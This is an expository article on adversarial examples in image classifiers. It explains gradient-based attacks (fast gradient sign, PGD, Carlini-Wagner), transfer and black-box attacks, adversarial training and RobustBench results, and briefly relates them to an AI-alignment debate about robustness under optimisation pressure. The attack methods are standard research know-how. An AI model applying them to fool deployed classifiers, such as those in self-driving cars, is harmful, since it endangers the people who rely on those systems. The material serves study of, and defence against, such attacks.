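# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and what they show about the worst-case robustness of learned knowledge

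## What adversarial examples are and what they are taken to show

An adversarial example is an input that a search procedure has altered so that a trained model gives a wrong answer, while people still see the original content. The best-known cases are photographs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the effect with two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye. A network labels the first "panda" and gives the second a different label. Researchers described the effect in neural networks in 2013. Attempts to remove it have made progress since then, but in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still judge such networks to be "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

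Adversarial examples interest even people who don't want to fool image classifiers, because they make it unclear what it means to be good at classifying images. The networks that fail on them are otherwise good at the task, sometimes very good.

### Image classifiers and how they learn

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures in ten classes, including cats, trucks and airplanes. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture is 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these to lie between 0 and 1. ImageNet is a larger collection of photographs, and its usual version has a thousand classes. Networks commonly process its pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

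An image classifier is a function that takes such a list, x, and returns a probability for each class c, written p(c | x). Its answer is the class with the highest probability. In a neural network, the function is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps determined by many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a measure of error called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss shows, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a batch of labelled pictures and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

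Training reduces the network's average loss over the pictures in the training set. This is meant to make the network do well on new pictures of the same kind, and it generally does. But ordinary training doesn't check how the network handles inputs outside the training set, even those very close to a training picture.

The same calculus also yields a gradient with respect to the pixels. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay about adversarial examples and AI alignment, emphasizes that the same property makes it easy to adjust a network to suit an image and just as easy to adjust an image so that the network gets it wrong.

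### Perturbations, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

The perturbation, δ, is the change an attacker adds to an image. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it is again a list of 3,072 numbers. A perturbation counts as small if its size, measured by a norm, does not exceed a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. The two most common norms are the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm, which is the ordinary Euclidean length, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

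The standard case on CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity budget of 8/255. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that digital images often use only 8 bits per pixel, which means that each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the full range. With an L2 budget of 0.5, also common, the attacker could shift a single value by half its range or spread the change evenly, moving each of the 3,072 values by a little over two steps.

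These norms stand in for human judgment. Researchers care about whether a person would still see a cat, and no program can settle that. So they choose a budget small enough to assume that a person would, and treat every picture within it as a picture of the same thing. Salvatore and colleagues say that a limit of this kind "often" makes the perturbation imperceptible. They are right to say only "often", because eight steps can leave a faint grain on a small picture. The grainy picture still shows a cat, which is all the definition requires.

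Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An image x with correct class c* counts toward robust accuracy only if the network classifies x + δ as c* for every δ whose norm is at most ε.

There are too many possible altered versions of an image to check one by one. At 8/255, each value has up to 17 possible settings (eight steps up, eight down, or unchanged), which makes roughly 10^3780 pictures around a single original. Researchers therefore run strong attacks and count an image as robustly classified if all of them fail. The resulting robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it.

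RobustBench is the usual place to look up such figures. It is a public leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. RobustBench scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. Some of these attacks use the network's internals, and others only query its outputs.

### One network, average case and worst case

WideResNet-28-10 is a common 28-layer design for image networks. Much of this literature uses a copy trained on CIFAR-10, with no defence against attacks, as a reference point. Salvatore and colleagues report that this copy has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at the standard budget. For every test image that the network classifies correctly, AutoAttack finds an altered version that it misclassifies, without changing any pixel value by more than eight steps.

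RobustBench also lists the network's accuracy on pictures with common corruptions, which are the faults that images pick up in ordinary use, such as noise. Its results side by side:

| Test of the standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered test images | 94.78% |
| Images with common corruptions | 73.46% |
| Worst perturbation found, L2 budget 0.5 | 0.00% |
| Worst perturbation found, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 0.00% |

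The corruption score belongs with the first row rather than the last two. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced tests of this kind, defines corruption robustness as average-case performance, or how often a classifier is right when corruptions are applied roughly as they occur in the world and without regard to the classifier. It defines adversarial robustness as worst-case performance on small changes tailored to the classifier.

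The standard network loses 21 percentage points of accuracy on corrupted pictures, so its average-case robustness is unimpressive. But better training can reduce this loss. Other networks on the RobustBench list for corruptions reach 92.78%, close to the standard network's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

The 94.78% and 0% figures are both correct. The first measures average-case robustness, which concerns inputs drawn from some distribution, and the second measures worst-case robustness, which concerns inputs chosen to make the network fail. With 10 to the power 3,780 candidates around each picture, the inputs that cause failure can be so rare that random sampling practically never finds one, yet every picture in the test set can still have one within reach.

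A score of 0% also depends on the perturbation budget. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy when the budget is zero, and it can only fall as the budget grows. It also measures a limited worst case. It takes the most damaging perturbation for each image, but it averages over ordinary test images and allows only perturbations within a tiny region around each one. A real attacker could choose unusual images or make larger changes.

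### The discovery

Security researchers found adversarial examples first, through work that had little to do with vision. Spammers had long evaded filters by disguising words typical of spam or adding words typical of honest mail, and earlier work had studied such evasion for simple classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which dates from 2013 but was posted online later, extended this work to any classifier whose output has a usable gradient. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and follows the gradient towards a "harmless" classification, staying within a maximum distance of the original sample.

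"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" first demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits, altering a 3 until a classifier labeled it a 7, even though the image only weakly resembled a 7. The main test was on a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords. Deleting content could break a file, so the attacker could only add keywords. With the detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that.

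A classifier can score well on a robustness test because the attack is weak. In the PDF experiment, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other classifiers because their output was nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, evasion became much more likely.

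Biggio and colleagues did not require the change to be invisible; invisibility hardly matters for a PDF as long as the file still works. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network classify an image differently, and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They tested small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as well as AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, and a network of about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. For every network and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. Their most famous figure shows pictures that AlexNet classified correctly before the change and as ostriches after it. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less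 than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of about the same size. They trained three small networks, each on half of the MNIST training set. The networks misclassified 2.0 to 2.1% of unaltered test digits and 2.2 to 2.6% of digits with random noise added. Each network misclassified every digit altered by the perturbations found for that network. This 100% error rate was guaranteed, because the search looked for perturbations that worked, but the experiment showed how small those perturbations could be. In another test, about half of the digits were still classified correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them.

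Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations somewhat and tested the altered digits on networks trained on the other half of the data. Those networks misclassified 22 to 50% of them, compared with under 3% of digits altered by random noise of equal size. Transfer counts against the idea that each network simply has its own random gaps.

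Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network that generalises well could be confused by images that look just like ordinary ones. They suggested that these confusing images might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every point on the number line. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such images occur.

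### The dispute about knowledge

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion. They wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores are not learning the "true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label, and compared them to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but a façade elsewhere. A classifier that works on the pictures cameras actually take is probably good enough for sorting holiday photographs. But *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a learned function that judges whether an action looks good may be unsafe as the guide for an enormous search over unnatural inputs, even if it is right virtually all the time on natural ones. This can happen without an enemy, because the system's own search supplies the optimisation pressure.

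That worry leads into a disagreement about advanced AI. Some writers hold that learned knowledge should be more robust than learned values, because false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which training then corrects, whereas a system with the wrong values may predict just as well. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues similarly that general capabilities generally lower the training loss, while alignment does not. Others answer that adversarial examples show knowledge failing too. What a cat looks like is a matter of fact, and training corrected the network on it many times, yet a modest search still finds a cat image that the network misclassifies. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, accepts that even superintelligent systems might never become adversarially robust. The dispute is over whether the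 knowledge a model learns from data breaks under deliberate search as easily as its safety behaviour, meaning conduct instilled by training, such as declining harmful requests.

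## How a small perturbation is found and why it changes the answer

### A sum of small changes

The simplest classifier with adversarial examples is a weighted sum. Such a classifier could tell cats from trucks by multiplying each of the D pixel values in a picture by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … , and it labels the picture "cat" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To change the label from "cat" to "truck", the attacker has to make w·δ as negative as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε.

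The attacker can choose the change to each pixel value separately. Where the weight is positive, lowering the value by ε lowers the score, and where the weight is negative, raising the value by ε does. The worst perturbation is therefore δ = −ε sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. If all the weights have the same size m, each change lowers the score by εm, and all D changes together lower it by εmD. Because ε limits the size of each change but not the number of changes, the total drop grows with the number of pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum.

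Random noise of the same maximum size moves the score much less. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size, the standard deviation, is εm√D. The worst perturbation therefore moves the score √D times as far as typical noise does, whatever the values of ε and m. This ratio is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values.

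Suppose every weight has size 0.02 and a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat scores +1. At the standard budget of 8/255, the worst perturbation lowers the score by 1.93, to −0.93, and the program's output changes to "truck". Changing each value by five of the eight permitted steps would have been enough to change the answer. Coin-toss noise typically moves the score by 0.035, so changing the answer would take a shift nearly 29 times as large. A standard bound on sums of coin tosses puts the probability of that below one in 10^179.

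Equal weights give the largest ratio, √D. With unequal weights, the ratio is the sum of the weights' sizes divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is less than √D. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio for CIFAR-10 is still large, at about 44.

A geometric version of the argument covers more than weighted sums. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied the distance from a picture to the decision boundary, the surface on which a classifier's answer changes. They proved that to reach a linear classifier's boundary, a step in a random direction must be about √D times as long as the shortest possible step, where D is the number of input dimensions. The same holds for a boundary that curves little enough. They also found that an attacker who can combine only k randomly chosen directions needs a perturbation about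 √(D/k) times the minimum length. If k is 1% of D, that is ten times the minimum, which people might still not notice.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) reports a gap of this kind for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The network classified 94.38% of unaltered pictures correctly and 91.31% of randomly perturbed ones, averaged over 100 draws per picture. Its accuracy fell to 1.25% when the perturbations were found by searching for damaging ones. A network trained on randomly perturbed pictures did no better under the same search, at 1.08%.

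Still, random noise did more harm to the real network than it would to the program with equal weights. Only 79.17% of the pictures kept their correct label in at least 99% of the random draws. So for about 15% of the pictures, the network labeled the original correctly but mislabeled more than 1% of its random variants. Those pictures must lie very close to a decision boundary. If the network were linear there, changing each value by less than one step in the right direction would be enough to cross it.

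### Following the gradient

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel value. But the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture shows how strongly each value affects the loss at that point, and an attacker can use it in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

δ = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the network's parameters, x the picture and y its correct label. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, leaving the parameters unchanged. This method is similar to ordinary training, as the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* points out: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model."

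Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to make the familiar pair of panda pictures. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, with an ε of 0.007. On the scale to which GoogLeNet converts pixel values, that is the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

On a linear classifier the method is exact, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on unaltered digits to 99% with ε at 0.25. A quarter of the full range is a large change, but these digits are nearly pure black and white and people still read them easily. The perturbation was a speckled pattern with no apparent connection to 3s or 7s. On the full set of ten digits at the same ε, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

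One step is a crude search, because the gradient at the original picture may be a poor guide a few steps away. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, recomputes it along the way:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
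4. Project the result back into the permitted region: reset any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used an α of 2 and a budget of 8, both on the scale from 0 to 255. At that step size, seven rounds are enough for the search to cross most of the permitted range and correct early mistakes.

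The extra rounds make the attack much stronger. Mądry and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained wide network that had 95.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell to 32.7% under the fast gradient sign method, to 4.1% under seven rounds of PGD and to 3.5% under twenty. Testing with the fast gradient sign method alone would have made the network seem about nine times as robust as it was.

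PGD can also miss the highest loss within the budget, because the loss has many local peaks and following the gradient leads to only one of them. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times for each of five pictures from each dataset. The searches ended at widely separated points but reached very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. The sample was small, but the result makes it unlikely that PGD usually fails because of a bad starting point.

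### Choosing the wrong answer

The attacks described so far aim for any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker aims for a particular wrong label, for instance by lowering the loss for that label instead of raising it for the correct one. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* shows a picture of a tabby cat that a network labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a barely visible perturbation, the network labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

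Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed the best-known targeted attack. It has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the target label t. In outline, it minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and f is zero or less exactly when the network's answer is t. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two aims. If it is too small, the search keeps the picture almost unchanged and never reaches the target. If it is too large, the search rushes to the target and makes a bigger change than it needs. Carlini and Wagner therefore try many values of c and favour the smallest that works.

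Much of the attack's strength comes from the choice of f. Across the seven versions that Carlini and Wagner compared, the size of the resulting perturbations differed by up to a factor of three. A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner define f as the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target. An f based on probabilities works less well, because a confident network gives the target a probability so close to zero that small changes to the picture barely move it. For one such f, the average gradient was about a millionth at the original picture and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single c works well at both.

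The attack succeeded on all 1,000 pictures tested from each dataset. With a randomly chosen target label, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.013 on CIFAR-10 (a little over three steps out of 255) and 0.006 on ImageNet (about one and a half steps). The fast gradient sign method reached a random target for only 51% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 2% of the ImageNet pictures, however large a change was allowed. A version that repeats small steps succeeded for 100% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 99% of the ImageNet pictures, with average changes of 0.014 and 0.01. So under the L-infinity norm, most of the improvement came from repeating small steps, and a modest remainder from the refined objective. The new attack improved more on earlier methods under the L2 norm, where its perturbations were at most half as large as those the best earlier methods needed.

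A small perturbation that makes a network choose a target class doesn't have to resemble that class. Carlini and Wagner started from an all-black image and, for each digit, searched for the smallest change that would make a network classify the image as that digit. An earlier, weaker attack had produced recognisable shapes for some digits, but their stronger attack produced none.

### Attacks without the gradient

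All of these searches require the network's internals, which the owner of a commercial system would normally keep private. An attacker who can only submit pictures and read the answers can still estimate the gradient if the answers include probabilities. The simplest method is to change one pixel value slightly, measure how the probability of the correct class changes, and repeat for every other value. This is slow, because one estimate takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150,529 for an ImageNet picture, each including one for the original. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute on the system's answers and attack the substitute, as in the early work on PDF filters.

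The substitute method relies on transfer, and transfer between similar networks can be almost complete. Mądry and colleagues trained a simple and a wide network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, with clean accuracies of 92.7% and 95.2%. They then made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another that had started from different random parameters:

| Examples made on | Tested on | Accuracy, fast gradient sign | Accuracy, PGD (7 rounds) |
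|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Another simple network | 32.9% | 6.6% |
| Simple network | Wide network | 34.9% | 10.9% |
| Wide network | Simple network | 27.6% | 1.4% |
| Wide network | Another wide network | 21.3% | 0.0% |

These error rates are far above those that Szegedy and colleagues found on handwritten digits. The conditions also favoured transfer, because the networks had closely related designs and the same training method. Mądry and colleagues call this probably the worst case. Oddly, the wide network classified 0.0% of the PGD examples made for its twin correctly, but 4.1% of those made for itself. An attack with full access to a network should do at least as well as one made for another network, so seven rounds evidently missed some adversarial examples.

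Averaging several networks offers little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks trained on handwritten digits from different random starts. The combination misclassified 91.1% of pictures altered to fool all twelve together and 87.9% of pictures altered to fool just one of them.

Adversarial examples can also work in the physical world. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work in which adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being photographed, and they take this to suggest that an attack on a self-driving car is realistic. A photograph shifts, blurs and relights a picture, so the attacker can't count on the exact pixel values reaching the network. Making an object in the street adversarial is harder still, because the camera may see it from many distances and angles. The attacker can allow for this by running the gradient search on the average loss over many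 simulated views, though this usually makes the change more visible.

### How far the linear account goes

Arithmetic is enough to show that linear classifiers have adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues made the bolder claim that neural networks have them for the same reason, because they too behave almost linearly. Designers build networks largely from almost linear parts because this makes the networks easier to train. One common part, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

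The account correctly predicts the gap between random and worst-case changes and explains why a single gradient step is so effective. It also correctly predicts that a perturbation's direction matters more than its exact endpoint, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions rather than lie scattered like the rational numbers, as Szegedy and colleagues had imagined. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture of a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction and found that the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of distances. Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's logit along the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version, for 1,000 pictures in each of two datasets, and found that it rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

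Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, if different networks all approximate the linear classifier that the same data would produce. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on adversarial examples made for a deep network. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A third kind of classifier, which responds only to pictures near a stored pattern, gave the same wrong answer as the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues didn't claim that linearity explained every shared mistake, and later work offers a rival explanation of transfer based on features of the data.

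Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps. If the loss were linear throughout the permitted region, a single step would find the worst perturbation and more steps would gain nothing. In fact, more steps cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 32.7% to 3.5%. In the same experiments, a wide network trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method scored 95.1% against that method but 0.0% against PGD, so its gradient at the original image had become almost useless for finding the adversarial examples that still existed nearby.

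Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear assumption. A network built from ReLUs is exactly linear within small regions and changes slope at their borders, and their method finds every border that a straight line crosses. Taken strictly, the linear assumption implies that a picture and its adversarial version lie in the same region, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found many borders between them. The line from the picture to its adversarial version also tended to cross more borders than a random line of the same length, with a median ratio of 1.36 for ordinarily trained networks in one comparison.

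Even with many borders, the account could still hold if the gradient hardly changed from one region to the next. So Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the way, and found an average difference of over 250%. They concluded that this falsified the account's basic assumption.

That verdict is right about the strict version, but it is hard to reconcile with the nearly straight lines that Carlini and Wagner measured. The two studies probably measured different things. A gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 components, and most of them can change a lot while the slope along the attacker's path stays fairly steady. The paths also differed, since one study followed a single gradient step and the other went to the closest adversarial example that a long search could find. A network can be linear enough along one path for small changes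 to add up without being linear in the whole neighbourhood.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's other result is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are too linear. Networks trained to resist attacks crossed as few as one-fifth as many borders over the same distance, which makes them more linear than ordinary networks. The worst-case shift of the weighted sum is εmD, so smaller weights make a classifier much harder to move without making it any less linear. Resistance to attack depends on how steep the score is compared with the correct answer's lead.

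The evidence for the correct answer can also add up over thousands of pixel values, so high dimension alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose that cats and trucks differed by 0.1 at every pixel value, always in the direction of the weight. Their scores would then differ by 0.1mD. With the boundary halfway between them, each class would have a lead of 0.05mD, and a perturbation of 8/255 could remove only about 0.031mD. This classifier would resist every attack within the budget, even though it would be linear and have 3,072 inputs. The program in the earlier example failed because its lead was smaller than the sum of the permitted changes, and the linear account doesn't explain why training so often produces classifiers like that one. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still listed local linearity as one of several proposed causes, alongside reliance on fragile but predictive features,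 badly placed decision boundaries and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

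## Adversarial training and other defences: how they work and how far they get

Adversarial training, the most successful defence so far, replaces the ordinary loss on each training picture with the highest loss that any change within the perturbation budget can produce.

### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as a single problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

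Here E is the average over pictures x with their labels y. The inner maximum is the highest loss J that an attacker can cause by choosing the perturbation δ. The outer minimum means that training looks for parameters θ that keep the average of these highest losses low. If the inner maximum for a picture is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the classifier gives the correct class more than half of the probability for every perturbation within the budget, so none of them can change its answer.

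Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for large networks, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight steps out of 255, their training loop works like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Move each picture to a random point within the budget, then run seven rounds of PGD with steps of size 2 against the network in its current state.
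3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.
4. Move the parameters a little in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Go on to the next batch, and compute a new perturbation whenever a picture comes up again.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes when the parameters do. Danskin's theorem justifies this under certain conditions, because the gradient of the maximum loss then equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation. The conditions don't strictly hold here, because ReLUs put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. But the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, so the approximation seems good enough.

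On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the wide network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 86.0% of PGD examples made for an ordinarily trained copy, but only 64.2% of those made for another adversarially trained copy. The method did far better on handwritten digits, with 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, at a budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", but hoped that robust networks might be within reach.

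Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks typically give the correct CIFAR-10 class a probability of 60 to 70%, while standard networks often give it 95% or more. Since the robust networks resist attacks despite a smaller lead for the correct answer, they must have become much less steep. This fits the earlier point that resistance depends on steepness compared with the lead.

Adversarial training needs a strong attack. The fast gradient sign method produces such a narrow set of perturbations that a network can learn to handle only those, as happened with the network that resisted this method but failed completely against PGD. Single-step training is still attractive because it takes less computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each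 training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that gives ResNet-18, a fairly small 18-layer network, a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10. Half of the training runs collapsed without an added safeguard, but all four runs that used it survived.

Adversarial training also needs a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some of them assigned every picture to the same class, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. A decision boundary that must stay some distance from every picture is more complicated than one that only has to separate the pictures, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

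### The record on CIFAR-10 and harder datasets

RobustBench shows how far adversarial training has come on CIFAR-10 at the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10, no defence | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Method of Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Fast adversarial training, PreActResNet-18 | 2020 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
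| Adversarial weight perturbation, WideResNet-28-10, extra data | 2020 | 88.25% | 60.04% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic pictures | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic pictures | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

More data accounts for much of the gain. Adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the pictures during training, reached only 56.17% without extra data, even with a larger network than the one in the table. The small PreActResNet-18 network scored 43.21% in 2020. It reached 58.50% a year later, when 100 million synthetic pictures from a generative model were added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures.

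Progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by 16 points between the 2018 entry and the best 2020 entry in the table, by 11 points over the next three years, and by less than 3 points after that. RobustBench still ranked the 73.71% network first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first.

Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks, clean accuracy averages 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary classifier in *VanillaBench*, which scores 99.50%. The leading robust network is 5.8 points below that classifier. It is only 1.1 points below the standard network, but it is much larger and had far more training data, so this gap understates the accuracy lost to robustness. One proposed reason for the loss is that ordinary networks gain accuracy from patterns that a small perturbation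 can reverse.

Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but a hundred classes, the top RobustBench entry has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. For ImageNet, researchers usually halve the perturbation budget to 4/255. The 30 robust ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench* average 46.69% robust accuracy at that budget. Their clean accuracy averages 73.12%, which is 8.5 points below that of ordinary networks of the same design. The ten most robust average 77.94% clean accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary network. In mid-2024 the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet was just under 60%.

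### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would close the rest of the gap on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted the resulting losses with a formula of this form:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resembled real ones, because poor pictures raise this remaining loss and make additional pictures less useful.

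According to the formula, the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its amount of training data. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%. More computation then raised the record to 73.71%.

Long-range predictions have robust accuracy levelling off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic pictures as good as real ones. Reaching the level that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times as many operations as the record network took, which was a little over 10^21.

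The figure of 10^30 is much less reliable than the measured 73.71%, because it extrapolates a curve over more than eight orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training recipe. A better training method would change the curve, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out. The ceiling also depends on the form of the equation, which allows for a permanent remainder E. Two versions of the fit put E at 0.48 and 0.52 for perfect synthetic data, but both include the term. The safer conclusion is that scaling up the current recipe alone would take an extremely large amount of compute.

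A ceiling below 100% could also come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack, including about 630 that it misclassified even without an attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, tried to classify the attacked versions. The people got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Under the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

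Many of the attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people gave the right label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the perturbation had made the picture look like another class. RobustBench counts such a picture as a failure of the network, even though it isn't an adversarial example, since people no longer see the original content.

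Invalid images make the network look less robust than it is, but they don't explain the gap between its accuracy and that of humans. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

The human accuracy estimate of 90.46% is rough. It is based on only three colleagues and counts them as correct on thousands of pictures they never saw. They also made mistakes on the unaltered versions, so some of the 727 invalid pictures were probably hard to recognise from the start. A larger problem is that the attack searched for pictures that would fool the network, and nobody ran a similar search for pictures that would fool people, so human worst-case accuracy could be lower than 90.46%.

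### Perturbations that training left out

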